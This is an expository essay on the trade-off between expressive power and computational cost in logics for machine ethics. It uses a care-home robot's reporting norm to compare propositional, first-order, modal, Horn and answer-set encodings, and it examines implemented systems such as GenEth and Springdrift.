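# Expressive Power and Computational Cost in Logics for Machine Ethics

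## Norms, logics and the cost of reasoning

Machine ethics is the study of how to build machines that act within moral and legal limits. In one long-standing approach, designers state those limits as norms, which specify what an agent must, may or must not do, and under what conditions. They translate the norms into a formal logic, and a program then derives what the machine has to do in the case at hand. People can read the norms, argue about them and check what follows from them. But when a logic is expressive enough for the norms people actually use, often no program can work out the consequences in time, or at all. Implemented systems therefore tend to use much less expressive logics, which leave out part of the norm.

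Take a norm for a robot in a care home:

> A robot that learns that a resident has fallen must tell some nurse on duty within five minutes, unless the resident is unhurt and has asked for privacy. If it told no nurse in time, it must call a doctor.

This norm poses five difficulties for a logic, though a new member of staff would understand it at first reading. The duty depends on belief, since a fall that the robot doesn't know about does not put it under this obligation. The norm involves quantification, because it covers any resident and requires some nurse without naming anybody. It has a deadline. It has an exception that applies only when two conditions hold together. Finally, its last sentence creates a duty that arises only after the first sentence has been violated.

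### Four kinds of logic

In propositional logic the smallest unit is a whole sentence, true or false. Connectives build larger sentences out of these units: "and" ($\land$), "or" ($\lor$), "not" ($\neg$), "if ... then" ($\to$). Let $f$ stand for "Ada has fallen", $u$ for "Ada is unhurt", $p$ for "Ada has asked for privacy" and $t$ for "the robot must tell a nurse about Ada". Then part of the norm becomes

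$$(f \land \neg(u \land p)) \to t$$

The formula preserves the exception, but the logic cannot separate out the "must" or the nurse within $t$, and Ada's neighbour Bert needs a separate formula.

First-order logic opens the box. It has predicates for properties and relations, variables for individuals, and the quantifiers $\forall$ ("for every") and $\exists$ ("there is"):

$$\forall x\,\big((\mathit{Resident}(x) \land \mathit{Fallen}(x)) \to \exists y\,(\mathit{Nurse}(y) \land \mathit{OnDuty}(y) \land \mathit{Told}(y,x))\big)$$

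The formula is true if, for every resident who has fallen, the robot has told a nurse on duty. It applies to all residents, including people who move in tomorrow. Leaving the exception aside, it describes a ward where the robot does what it should, but it doesn't express that the robot is obliged to do so.

Modal logic adds operators that qualify a sentence, such as $K$ for "the robot knows that". When the operator means "it is obligatory that" or "it is permitted that", logicians call it a deontic operator; the usual symbol for obligation is $O$. With $n$ for "the robot tells a nurse about Ada",

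$$K f \to O n$$

means that if the robot knows of the fall, it is obliged to tell a nurse. On the standard reading $Kf$ is true when $f$ holds in every situation compatible with the robot's information, and $On$ is true when $n$ holds in every acceptable situation. So the truth of one formula depends on many situations at once, and a reasoning program has to keep track of them.

Higher-order logic has quantifiers over properties as well as individuals:

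$$\forall P\,\big(\mathit{Excuse}(P) \to \forall x\,(P(x) \to \neg\mathit{Due}(x))\big)$$

If a resident has any property that counts as an excuse, no report is due about them. One such property is "unhurt and has asked for privacy", and the home can add others without changing the formula.

### Questions a machine may have to answer

How much computation a logic requires depends on the question being asked. One such question is whether a knowledge base $KB$ entails a sentence $\alpha$, written $KB \models \alpha$, which means that every interpretation that satisfies all the sentences in $KB$ also satisfies $\alpha$. An interpretation fixes what the symbols stand for; in propositional logic it is a list of which letters are true. In *A Fundamental Tradeoff in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, Levesque and Brachman (1985) treat answering entailment questions as the central service of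 any system that stores knowledge. The care robot's controller faces such a question whenever it has to work out, from the norms and the known facts, whether the robot must tell a nurse now.

Designers also need to check consistency, which means checking whether a set of sentences can all be true together. Suppose the home adds a norm against disturbing nurses during the medication round. Someone should check whether the robot can still comply with all its norms when Ada falls and every nurse on duty is doing the round. In a logic with negation, a program that checks entailment can also check consistency, and vice versa, because $KB$ entails $\alpha$ exactly when $KB$ together with $\neg\alpha$ is inconsistent.

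Model checking tests whether a formula is true in one given model, rather than in all models. Given a full log of last night's falls, shifts and messages, a program can go through the residents one by one and check whether the robot followed the norm. This usually takes much less computation than checking entailment, but somebody has to supply the complete model.

### Measuring the cost

A type of question is decidable if some procedure always stops with the correct yes or no. It is semi-decidable if some procedure stops with a yes whenever that is the correct answer, but may run forever when the answer is no. First-order entailment is only semi-decidable. A program can list all possible proofs and will eventually reach a proof of the conclusion if it follows from the premises. If it does not follow, the program may never stop, and a robot waiting for the result has no way to determine from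 the delay whether a proof will eventually appear.

Propositional entailment is decidable because a program can check every combination of true and false, but there may be too many combinations to check in time. Suppose the robot tracks five yes-or-no facts about each resident: fallen, unhurt, asked for privacy, nurse told in time, doctor called. Seven residents make 35 facts and $2^{35}$ combinations, about 34 billion. At a billion per second, the check takes 34 seconds. An eighth resident brings it to $2^{40}$ combinations and 18 minutes, well past the deadline. Twenty residents make 100 facts, and the check would take about 40 trillion years. A procedure whose steps grew as the square of the number of facts would need 10,000 steps for the same twenty residents.

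This contrast underlies the standard classes of problems. P contains the problems that a program can solve in time that grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the input, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. These problems are called tractable. NP contains the problems in which every yes answer has short evidence that a program can check in polynomial time. Propositional consistency is in NP because one combination of truth values that makes all the sentences true proves that they are consistent. coNP contains the problems in which every no answer has such evidence. Propositional entailment is in coNP because one combination that makes the premises true and the conclusion false refutes it, though a yes answer may have no short proof.

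The polynomial hierarchy builds on these two classes by alternating "there is" and "for every". One example is the question of whether the home can drop at most $k$ of its norms so that no situation brings the remaining ones into conflict. This question is one level above NP and coNP, because a program would have to find a choice of norms and then check every situation for that choice. PSPACE contains the problems a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes the whole hierarchy, and consistency in the basic modal logic is among its hardest problems.

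A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. The terms coNP-hard and coNP-complete are defined the same way for coNP. Such problems are intractable only if P differs from NP, which nobody has proved. Most computer scientists expect that P ≠ NP, including the complexity theorists Lance Fortnow and Scott Aaronson, who disagree about when a proof will come. Fortnow expects none in his lifetime, by human or machine (*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, Computational Complexity blog, 3 December 2026). On 23 November, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the conjecture (*AI and P vs NP problem*, The News International, 2026). Two days later, Aaronson wrote that he felt a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far" (quoted in Basu and Sabin, *Rumors swirl that AI models have already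 cracked math secrets too dangerous*, 2026).

The estimate of how fast the running time must grow has changed. Until October 2026 many researchers assumed the exponential-time hypothesis, under which every algorithm for 3-SAT, the consistency problem for propositional formulas made of three-way "or" clauses, needs time $2^{cn}$ for some fixed $c > 0$, where $n$ is the number of variables. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes this, and so does a parallel paper from OpenAI. Fortnow gives the OpenAI bound as roughly $2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$ in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The refutation changes nothing for a care home, because Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is still an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, far more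 than any computer could store. Fortnow concludes in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of OpenAI's algorithm will ever beat the search method that practical solvers already use.

A proof that P equals NP would not remove every obstacle either. The polynomial hierarchy would collapse into P, but a polynomial-time algorithm might still be too slow to use, and first-order entailment would remain undecidable.

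### Where the cost comes from

Levesque and Brachman observed that the difficulty of reasoning correctly in a language rises steeply with what the language can express. Full first-order logic is undecidable. Even without quantifiers, a restriction they regard as reducing the logic almost to triviality, entailment is still coNP-complete. The limit comes from the problem rather than any particular algorithm, and it also applies to English and any other language that can express what first-order logic can.

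These results concern the worst case, and Levesque and Brachman grant that a theorem prover may do well on a wide range of questions. A mathematician with an open problem can let one run for months. They contrast this with a robot that must find out whether it is raining before it acts, and gets stuck on a minor but logically difficult subgoal. The robot might do all right on average, but nobody could tell them what an average question looks like. Solvers have improved enormously since 1985, and Computational Complexity points out that P ≠ NP is compatible with solvers that work fine on the problems people care about. Still, a good record on past problems doesn't guarantee that a solver will finish the next one in time, and a robot with five minutes needs something close to that guarantee.

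An obvious remedy is a time limit, so that the prover returns "unknown" if it has found nothing after four minutes. Levesque and Brachman count this as a pseudo-solution. The prover always returns an answer, but that answer depends on how the prover works as well as on what the sentences mean. For the care robot, "unknown" might mean either that no duty follows from the norms or that the prover needed another second.

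They trace the cost to incomplete knowledge. Mathematicians use quantifiers to describe infinite collections, but the domains in a knowledge base are usually finite. There, they write, the expressive power of first-order logic determines "not so much what can be said, but what can be left unsaid". A sentence can state that Bill or George is Sue's parent without specifying which, or that Bill has a male cousin without identifying him.

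If a database table lists everyone on duty, and the system assumes that the list is complete, a program can find the number of nurses by counting rows. Suppose instead that the robot hears a thud from the room that Ada and Bert share. It knows that neither has asked for privacy and that one of them has fallen, but not which one. It must tell a nurse, but it can't derive this duty directly from "Ada has fallen" or "Bert has fallen", because it doesn't know either to be true. A program has to suppose that Ada fell and derive the duty, then do the same for Bert.

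A single either-or statement adds little work, but each further one doubles the number of cases to check. The lecture slides *The Tradeoff between Expressiveness and Tractability* (Brachman and Levesque, 2005) show this with linear equations, which a standard method solves quickly. Given $x - y = 1$ and either $x + 2y = 4$ or $3x - y = 7$, the method must run twice, giving $y = 1$ in one case and $y = 2$ in the other, before anyone can conclude that $y > 0$. With thirty such either-or statements, there are $2^{30}$ systems to solve, about a billion.

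Even when a knowledge base is complete, a program may have to work through cases to find out what it entails. The slides give the example of a base containing $p \lor q$, $\neg p \lor q$ and $\neg p \lor \neg q$, which together imply that $p$ is false and $q$ is true. Brachman and Levesque therefore reserve the word "vivid" for a knowledge base that explicitly lists whether each atomic sentence is true or false. A vivid base fixes a single interpretation, so entailment reduces to model checking.

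Many languages fall between vivid lists and full first-order logic in expressive power, and a small addition to one can greatly increase the computation that reasoning requires. The 1985 paper examines FL, a small language for describing classes of things. FL can describe a ward where every nurse is trained and, using an operator that narrows a relation, a ward where every *night* nurse is trained. The reasoning task is to decide whether one description covers everything that another does. Without the narrowing operator, a program can compare the descriptions part by part, in time that grows with the square of their length. With it, the problem is coNP-hard, because parts of a description can together imply something that neither implies alone. For example, if all night nurses are trained and all senior nurses carry a key, then all senior night nurses are trained and carry a key. Such interactions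 are enough to encode all of propositional logic.

Levesque and Brachman prefer the solution of limiting what the knowledge base can leave open, for example by admitting only Horn clauses, which are rules with at most one conclusion and conditions linked by "and". Whether designers should restrict the language at all is still disputed.

### Equal power at unequal cost

So far "expressive" has been a loose word. Baader (1990), in *A Formal Definition for the Expressive Power of Knowledge Representation Languages*, objects that without a definition nobody can prove that a language is unable to express something. Baader's definition compares models. Let $\Gamma_1$ be a set of sentences in one language and $\Gamma_2$ a set in another. $\Gamma_2$ expresses $\Gamma_1$ if there is a mapping $\psi$ from the predicates of $\Gamma_1$ to those of $\Gamma_2$ such that every model $M_1$ of $\Gamma_1$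 has a partner $M_2$ among the models of $\Gamma_2$, and every model of $\Gamma_2$ a partner among those of $\Gamma_1$, with

$$R^{M_1} = \psi(R)^{M_2} \quad \text{for every predicate } R \text{ in } \Gamma_1$$

Here $R^{M_1}$ is the set of things (or pairs of things) to which $R$ applies in $M_1$. $\Gamma_2$ may use auxiliary predicates, which the comparison ignores. The match must hold in both directions, since otherwise a set of sentences that excluded nothing would express everything. One language can express another if it has a suitable $\Gamma_2$ for every $\Gamma_1$ in the other, and two languages have the same expressive power if each can express the other.

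Two languages with the same expressive power by this standard can differ in how much computation reasoning requires. Baader compares two small languages for defining concepts. In one, definitions may refer to other defined concepts. In the other, the author must unfold each definition, replacing every defined concept with its own definition until only basic terms remain. Unfolding does not change the models, so the languages have the same power. Yet deciding whether one concept covers another takes quadratic time in the unfolded language and is coNP-complete in the other.

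The explanation is the size of the input. Suppose that each definition mentions the previous one twice:

$$D_{k+1} = (\forall R{:}D_k) \sqcap (\forall S{:}D_k)$$

This defines the things whose $R$-relatives and $S$-relatives all fall under $D_k$. Thirty such lines fit on a page, but the last one, when unfolded, contains $2^{30}$ copies of $D_0$, so a procedure that is quadratic in the unfolded length is impractical. Baader concludes that the compact language is preferable despite its worse complexity class.

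Expressive power can also grow without a change of complexity class. Baader proves that adding "has at least one $R$" to the unfolded language makes it strictly more expressive. The test still takes quadratic time.

Designers make much the same trade when they replace the norm about every resident with one copy for each named resident, a step called grounding. On a ward with a fixed list of forty names, the copies may rule out exactly the same situations as the original norm. The reasoner then works in a simpler logic, but on an input forty times as long.

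## Horn clauses and propositional rules

Many of the rule languages in machine ethics build on the Horn clause, the restriction that Levesque and Brachman favoured. A literal is a letter such as $f$ or its negation $\neg f$, and a clause joins literals with "or". A Horn clause contains at most one literal without a negation sign. The lecture slides *Horn Formulas* rewrite such clauses as if-then statements, which come in three shapes:

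$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{rule:}\quad & \neg A \lor \neg B \lor C \;\equiv\; (A \land B) \to C\\
\text{fact:}\quad & A \;\equiv\; \top \to A\\
\text{constraint:}\quad & \neg A \lor \neg B \;\equiv\; (A \land B) \to \bot
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $\top$ is always true and $\bot$ is always false, so the constraint forbids $A$ and $B$ from both being true. A rule can't have an "or" in its conclusion, but it can have one among its conditions, because "if $A$ or $B$, then $C$" splits into the two rules "if $A$, then $C$" and "if $B$, then $C$".

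The care robot's exception must be rewritten to fit Horn form. The formula $(f \land \neg(u \land p)) \to t$ turns into the clauses $\neg f \lor u \lor t$ and $\neg f \lor p \lor t$. Each has two unnegated literals, so neither is Horn. A designer can fix this by replacing $\neg u$ with a letter for "Ada is hurt" and $\neg p$ with a letter for "Ada has made no privacy request". The exception then becomes two Horn rules. One imposes the duty if Ada has fallen and is hurt, and the other imposes it if she has fallen and made no request. To use these rules, the robot needs positive evidence that Ada is hurt or that she made no request. If it has evidence only of the fall, no duty follows. The same is true of the original formula, though most nurses would read "unless" differently.

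### Forward chaining

Take these clauses about Ada:

1. $\mathit{thud} \land \mathit{silence} \to \mathit{fallen}$
2. $\mathit{fallen} \land \mathit{hurt} \to \mathit{report}$
3. $\mathit{fallen} \land \mathit{noRequest} \to \mathit{report}$
4. $\mathit{report} \land \mathit{late} \to \mathit{doctor}$
5. $\mathit{fallen} \land \mathit{inBed} \to \bot$

The letter $\mathit{late}$ means that five minutes have passed and no nurse knows, and a clock outside the logic has to supply it. Tonight's facts are $\mathit{thud}$, $\mathit{silence}$ and $\mathit{noRequest}$.

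Forward chaining starts with every letter false. It repeatedly looks for a clause whose conditions are all true and whose conclusion is false, and makes the conclusion true. The three facts have no conditions, so they become true first. Rule 1 then yields $\mathit{fallen}$, and rule 3 yields $\mathit{report}$. Rules 2 and 4 never apply because they need $\mathit{hurt}$ and $\mathit{late}$ respectively, which remain false. No further clause applies, so the procedure stops with $\mathit{report}$ as the robot's duty. If the bed sensor had also reported $\mathit{inBed}$, clause 5 would have led to $\bot$, and the procedure would have returned "unsatisfiable".

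The procedure makes a letter true only if it is true in every model of the clauses. The result is therefore the smallest model, and a letter follows from the clauses exactly when it is true in that model. The program never has to suppose that a letter is true, then suppose that it is false, and compare the results.

A simple implementation rereads all the clauses after each new conclusion, which takes quadratic time. Krötzsch (2016), in *Expressive Power and Complexity of Datalog*, credits Dowling and Gallier (1984) with proving that linear time is enough. A linear-time program keeps a counter for each rule, showing how many of its conditions are not yet established, and a list for each letter of the rules in which it is a condition. When a letter becomes true, the program lowers the counter of each rule on that letter's list by one. When a counter reaches zero, the rule's conclusion becomes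 true. Since the program handles each occurrence of a letter at most once, the total work grows in proportion to the length of the rules. The five clauses above contain 14 occurrences of letters, so the clauses for twenty residents contain only 280.

Propositional Horn entailment is nonetheless as hard as any problem in P, since, as Krötzsch notes, every such problem translates into it. This does not mean that every problem in P has a linear-time solution, because the translation can make the input longer.

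### Variables and function symbols

Datalog adds variables to Horn rules, so that one rule covers all residents:

$$\mathit{Fallen}(x) \land \mathit{NoRequest}(x) \to \mathit{Report}(x)$$

Datalog remains decidable because a Datalog program mentions only finitely many individuals, so a reasoner can in principle ground the rules and run forward chaining on the result. If the rules are fixed and only the facts vary, answering a query takes polynomial time. If the rules are also part of the input, the problem is complete for exponential time, since a rule with $m$ variables has $N^m$ instances over $N$ individuals.

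Function symbols remove the guarantee. Suppose the home needs to represent time and adds $\mathit{next}(t)$ for the minute after $t$. The rule "a report due at $t$ and not yet made is still due at $\mathit{next}(t)$" generates $\mathit{next}(0)$, $\mathit{next}(\mathit{next}(0))$ and so on, and forward chaining never finishes. Another procedure might handle this rule, but no procedure can handle all such rules. Andréka and Németi prove in *The generalised completeness of Horn predicate-logic as a programming language* that every computable function can be defined by a finite set of Horn clauses. A procedure that decided every question about such clauses would therefore also decide whether an arbitrary program halts, which is impossible, so Horn form alone does not make reasoning decidable, let alone tractable.

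### Why "Ana or Ben" has no Horn equivalent

Ana and Ben are the nurses on duty tonight, so "tell some nurse" amounts to "tell Ana or tell Ben", which is $a \lor b$ in propositional logic. No set of Horn clauses is equivalent to this formula.

The intersection of two models is the model that makes a letter true exactly when both of them do. Suppose $m_1$ and $m_2$ both satisfy the Horn clause $(B_1 \land \dots \land B_k) \to H$, and let $m$ be their intersection. If $m$ makes some $B_i$ false, it satisfies the clause trivially. If $m$ makes all of $B_1, \dots, B_k$ true, then so do $m_1$ and $m_2$. Both therefore make $H$ true, and so does $m$. If the clause is a constraint, with $\bot$ in place of $H$, then neither $m_1$ nor $m_2$ can make all of $B_1, \dots, B_k$ true, so $m$ can't either. The models of a set of Horn clauses are therefore closed under intersection.

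The formula $a \lor b$ has three models: the robot tells only Ana, only Ben, or both. In the intersection of the first two, the robot tells nobody, which violates the norm. *Horn Approximations of Empirical Data* (Kautz, Kearns and Selman, 1994) states that a propositional theory has a Horn equivalent if and only if its models are closed under intersection, and credits the result to McKinsey (1943) and Dechter and Pearl (1992). Designers can therefore use closure as an exact test of whether a norm can be expressed in Horn clauses.

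Horn reasoning is fast for the same reason. Garg's *Horn and 2-SAT Satisfiability* derives the unique least model from the fact that the models of a Horn formula are closed under intersection, and forward chaining works because there is only one such model to find. The formula $a \lor b$, which is not Horn, has two minimal models and no least one.

Auxiliary letters do not help, because the intersection of two models of a Horn theory is also a model. If a Horn theory allows the robot to tell only Ana and also allows it to tell only Ben, it therefore has a model in which the robot tells neither, whatever values the auxiliary letters have. So Horn theories are also less expressive than full propositional logic by Baader's definition, which ignores auxiliary predicates.

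Reversing the meaning of a letter can turn one norm into a Horn clause but stop another from being one. If $b'$ stands for "the robot does not tell Ben", then $a \lor b$ becomes $b' \to a$, which is Horn. But the rule "if the robot tells Ben, Ben leaves the medication round" becomes $b' \lor r$, which is not Horn. The designer may or may not find a choice of letters that makes every norm Horn.

An alternative that takes less computation is to use a single letter $s$ for "the robot tells some nurse" and add the rules $a \to s$ and $b \to s$. The robot can then derive that it must bring about $s$, and can recognise that telling Ben does so. But it cannot derive that it must tell Ana when Ben is off sick. That step requires $s \to (a \lor b)$, which puts the "or" back in the conclusion.

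### Measuring the loss

If a norm has no Horn equivalent, a designer can look for its closest Horn approximations. *Knowledge Compilation and Theory Approximation* (Kautz and Selman, 1996) defines two kinds. An upper bound is a Horn theory that the norm entails, so it allows everything the norm allows and possibly more. A lower bound is a Horn theory that entails the norm, so it allows nothing the norm forbids. There is always one best upper bound, up to logical equivalence, but there may be many best lower bounds.

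Neither the weaker nor the stronger versions of $a \lor b$ work well. Closing its three models under intersection adds the only remaining combination, in which the robot tells nobody, so the best weaker version rules out nothing and a silent robot would comply with it. The best stronger versions are $a$ ("tell Ana") and $b$ ("tell Ben"). Under "tell Ana", a robot that finds Ana busy and tells Ben instead has broken its rule, even though it has done exactly what the home wanted. With twelve nurses on duty, the original norm allows twelve ways of telling exactly one nurse. Each stronger version allows only one of them, and the weaker version still permits silence.

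The same thing happens if a designer derives the norm from examples, the case Kautz and colleagues study. Suppose the log of good conduct contains one night when the robot told only Ana and another when it told only Ben. The tightest Horn theory that fits both nights also admits a night when the robot tells nobody. More examples of the same sort don't change this, because every Horn theory that admits the two nights also admits their intersection.

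The weaker version isn't always empty. In the shared room from the previous section, the robot knows that Ada or Bert has fallen and that either fall calls for a report:

$$\mathit{adaFell} \lor \mathit{bertFell}, \qquad \mathit{adaFell} \to \mathit{report}, \qquad \mathit{bertFell} \to \mathit{report}$$

Kautz and Selman compute the best upper bound by combining pairs of clauses in which the same letter occurs with opposite signs, provided at least one clause in the pair is not Horn. Combining the "or" statement with the rule about Ada gives $\mathit{bertFell} \lor \mathit{report}$. Combining this with the rule about Bert gives $\mathit{report}$, a Horn clause that is the best upper bound of the whole theory. The approximation keeps the duty to report but loses the information about who may have fallen.

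Kautz and Selman propose using the two bounds together. The answer to a query is yes if the weaker theory entails the query, and no if the stronger theory does not. Both checks take linear time. If neither check settles the query, the system can fall back on slow reasoning or return "don't know". Kautz and Selman suggest that a robot might go and look instead.

The bounds cannot be computed in polynomial time unless P equals NP, because they are consistent exactly when the original theory is. Kautz and Selman regard this computation as compilation, done once, with the time recovered over many later questions. A home could compile its norms overnight, but the thud, which introduces the "or", comes while the robot is at work. Kautz and Selman leave updates between questions to future research.

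### When the loss is harmless

In the shared room, a system restricted to Horn clauses fails because it cannot record that one of two people has fallen. *When logic lays down the law* (Jespersen, Borges and colleagues, 2018) takes an example from Robaldo and Sun in which the same limitation would produce the right result. Anyone who commits crime $A$ or crime $B$ must spend two years in prison. Someone has committed $A$ or $B$, but nobody can show which. In classical logic, it follows that this person must spend two years in prison. A court would not impose the sentence, because it lacks the evidence to convict them of either crime.

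This case has exactly the same logical form as the shared room. A Horn program with the two sentencing rules, and only proven crimes as facts, yields no sentence, which matches the court's decision. Classical reasoning yields a sentence, and so does Kautz and Selman's best weaker version, which here consists only of the conclusion that the defendant receives the sentence. Using that approximation would therefore lead to an injustice that the cruder Horn program avoids.

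The two cases differ in what triggers the norm. The duty to report applies whenever someone has fallen, since a fall is just as dangerous when the robot can't tell who fell. The penalty depends on a conviction, which requires proof of a particular crime. Jespersen and colleagues remark that constructive logic follows reasoning about evidence more closely than classical logic does. In constructive logic, a proof of "$A$ or $B$" has to contain a proof of $A$ or a proof of $B$, so the prosecution could not establish its premise.

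Horn rules match the court here because the programmer included only proved facts, so the match does not show that they are the better logic for law. In a more expressive logic, the programmer could write "it is proved that" explicitly and keep the two readings separate. The care home can fix the Horn version by adding a letter for "a thud in the shared room" and a rule from it to $\mathit{report}$. This works for any uncertain situation, but only if somebody thought of it in advance.

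### Negation as failure and answer sets

Plain Horn rules are also limited in handling "unless". Krötzsch notes that whatever follows from a Datalog program still follows after someone adds more facts. Once the robot has derived the duty to report, it cannot withdraw that conclusion when it later learns about Ada's wishes.

The usual remedy is negation as failure. In the body of a rule, "not $p$" holds if the program has no way to derive $p$. In the notation of logic programs, where the conclusion comes before ":-" and commas mean "and", the exception becomes:

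```
report :- fallen, not exempt.
exempt :- unhurt, asked_privacy.
```

If the robot knows only of the fall, `exempt` is not derivable and the robot must report. If it then learns that Ada is unhurt and has asked for privacy, the duty no longer applies. Staff would read the norm the same way. However, this approach also treats a missing fact as false, which is risky when the fact is missing because a sensor is broken. If the home makes "not `told`" a condition of the duty to call a doctor, a lost log entry is enough to trigger an unnecessary call.

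When rules can depend on what other rules fail to derive, the dependencies may be circular, so we need a definition of what follows from a program. Answer set programming defines this with a test, which Wright (2018) sets out for legal norms in *Rightful Machines*. The test starts with a guessed set $S$ of conclusions. It deletes every rule that contains "not $p$" for some $p$ in $S$, then removes the remaining "not" conditions from the other rules. The resulting rules contain no "not", so forward chaining can compute their consequences. If these are exactly $S$, then $S$ is an answer set.

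Applied to the two nurses:

```
report.
tell_ana :- report, not tell_ben.
tell_ben :- report, not tell_ana.
```

If the guess is `report` alone, both rules survive and their consequences include telling Ana and telling Ben, which does not match the guess. If the guess is `report` and `tell_ana`, the rule for Ben drops out and the rule for Ana loses its "not". The consequences are then `report` and `tell_ana`, which match. The guess with `tell_ben` works in the same way. If the guess is that the robot tells both nurses, both rules drop out and only `report` follows, so the guess fails. The program therefore has two answer sets, and in each the robot tells exactly one nurse, so two rules express a choice that no Horn theory could.

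Reasoning with these rules requires search. *Trichotomy and Dichotomy Results on the Complexity of Reasoning* (2010) restates the known result that deciding whether a propositional program of this kind has an answer set is NP-complete. Checking one candidate takes linear time, but $n$ pairs of rules like those for Ana and Ben produce $2^n$ candidates, all of which could be answer sets. For disjunctive programs, which allow "tell Ana or tell Ben" directly as a conclusion, the same problem is one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy, because checking a candidate also requires checking that no smaller set would do. According to *Logic programs with propositional connectives and aggregates* (2008), the problem is also at that level for rules with a single conclusion if their conditions may contain if-then statements.

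Variables increase the complexity again. *Complexity results for answer set programming* places consistency checking for disjunctive programs with variables in $\mathrm{NEXP}^{\mathrm{NP}}$, the class of problems solvable by guessing exponentially long evidence and checking it using a subroutine that answers NP questions in one step.

### How implemented systems write norms

The best-known early legal program avoided most of these drawbacks. In *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (1986), Sergot, Sadri, Kowalski and colleagues wrote a statute as Horn rules extended with negation as failure. Under the Act, a person born in the United Kingdom after it took effect is a citizen if a parent was a citizen or was settled there. Because the "or" is in the conditions, this provision can be split into two Horn rules. The Act also treats an abandoned newborn as having such a parent unless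 the contrary is shown, which can be expressed with negation as failure.

The statute was a good fit because it hardly tells anyone what to do. Akinkunmi and Babalola (2018), in *Knowledge Representation for High-Level Norms and Violation Inference in Logic Programming*, use Sergot's distinction between qualification norms, which define a legal status, and norms of conduct, which set out how an agent should behave and can be violated. The Nationality Act consists mostly of qualification norms. A program in the same style could represent the conditions and exception in the care robot's rule, and its reference to any resident. But its conclusion would be a status, "a report about Ada is due", and nothing in the program would distinguish this obligation from any other status.

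GenEth, a program by Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson, has rules that compare two actions. Each action has a score for how far it satisfies or violates each duty. A rule prefers one action to the other if the differences between their scores reach certain thresholds. With invented numbers, the care robot's exception might look like this:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\Delta\mathit{harmPrevention} \ge 3 \;&\to\; \mathit{prefer}(\mathit{tell}, \mathit{wait})\\
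\Delta\mathit{harmPrevention} \ge 1 \,\land\, \Delta\mathit{privacy} \ge -1 \;&\to\; \mathit{prefer}(\mathit{tell}, \mathit{wait})
\end{aligned}
$$

If Ada is hurt, telling scores three points more on preventing harm, and the upper rule applies. If Ada is unhurt, the gain is one point, and the lower rule applies unless Ada has asked for privacy, which subtracts two points. Both rules are Horn clauses, and evaluating them takes a few subtractions. The form handles the joint exception well, but it can represent the deadline, the choice among nurses and the duty after a violation only as further numbers that someone works out beforehand. It also ranks actions without requiring any, so it cannot express that both options are forbidden.

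Springdrift (Brady, 2026), a runtime for agents that use large language models and run for weeks, simplifies norms much further. The system first scores how far a proposed action departs from what the operator wants. By default, an action that scores below 0.35 goes ahead without being checked against any norms. Above that, the system translates the flagged features into user-side norms and compares each with the operator's norms. The part of the system that resolves conflicts represents a norm by only three values: one of 14 fixed priority levels, one of three deontic operators (required, ought, indifferent), and a flag for whether the action is possible. Six axioms settle each pair. For example, the norm with the higher priority level wins, and if the levels are equal, the norm with the stronger deontic operator wins. Eight further rules then turn the results into a verdict to accept, modify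 or reject.

That makes $14 \times 3 \times 2 = 84$ possible norms and 7,056 pairs, all of which Brady tested. Every pair received a result, repeated runs agreed, and strengthening a norm never weakened its position. No other form of norm in this section allows such a complete check, which is possible here because the calculus does not represent what a norm is about. If "tell a nurse" is a requirement at the level of physical safety and "respect Ada's privacy" is one at the lower level of professional ethics, reporting takes priority whether or not Ada is hurt. If the levels are swapped, silence takes priority even if Ada is bleeding. The exception depends on two facts about Ada, so the language model that supplies the norms would have to apply it before the calculus begins, along with the deadline and the duty to call a doctor.

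A complete check can also miss mistakes about what the rules mean. One axiom makes a norm inert if its action is impossible. Half of the 84 norms are flagged as impossible, so 5,292 of the pairs include at least one such norm. Brady's count for this axiom is 3,528, the result of testing only one norm in each pair. The worked examples also apply one verdict rule inconsistently. The rule prohibits an action when the higher level wins a conflict and that level is legal or above. In Brady's example of an unreviewed report to a client, the operator's legal norm outranks the request, so the rule prohibits sending the report. The operator's legal norm also outranks the request in the example of harmless research for an internal briefing, but the research goes ahead because the rule is said to apply only when a request overrides a legal norm. On that reading, the rule would not have prohibited sending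 the report either. Brady presents the calculus as experimental and claims no safety guarantee for it.

Logic programs with negation as failure keep the content that Springdrift discards. Pereira and Saptawijaya's programs, some of which model the doctrine of double effect, treat the available actions as hypotheses, derive the consequences of each and use constraints to discard unacceptable actions. A care robot built this way could reject every plan in which the fall goes unreported and choose among the rest. However, the results depend heavily on how the programmer interprets a rule. Wright examines a program by Ganascia about lying to a murderer who asks where the victim is. The program encodes Benjamin Constant's principle that nobody has a right to a truth that harms others. The principle might also permit telling the truth, but all the program's answer sets require the lie because its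 rules cannot distinguish "may" from "must".

Wright's own proposal puts the distinction into the conclusions, with `ob(...)` for obligatory and `pe(...)` for permissible, and is designed to expose conflicts. Suppose the home has one norm to tell a nurse about a fall and another not to disturb nurses during the medication round. The obvious encoding makes each an exception to the other. When Ada falls during the round, both exceptions apply and no duty remains. Wright found the same outcome for a minor who kills, under a rule that killers should be punished and another that minors should not. The remedy is to give each norm a qualification that the program may switch on or off:

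```
ob(tell)  :- fallen, not qual(r1).
qual(r1)  :- not ob(tell).
ob(-tell) :- round, not qual(r2).
qual(r2)  :- not ob(-tell).
:- ob(tell), ob(-tell).
```

The last line is a constraint against contradictory duties. The program has one answer set in which the robot must tell a nurse, one in which it must not, and one in which neither norm is in force. Wright removes the third with a rule that produces a contradiction whenever there is no ruling. The home must then choose between the remaining two. If it gives priority to falls, the programmer adds `qual(r2) :- fallen`, which leaves one answer set.

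Wright wants a legitimate public authority to make such decisions, and objects to logics that automatically prefer the more specific rule. That is reasonable for legislation, but a robot that meets an unforeseen conflict may have only minutes to choose between two answer sets, with no authority available to consult. Wright acknowledges that a full system would need fallback rules. The system would also have to search, because each norm that can be switched on or off can double the number of combinations.

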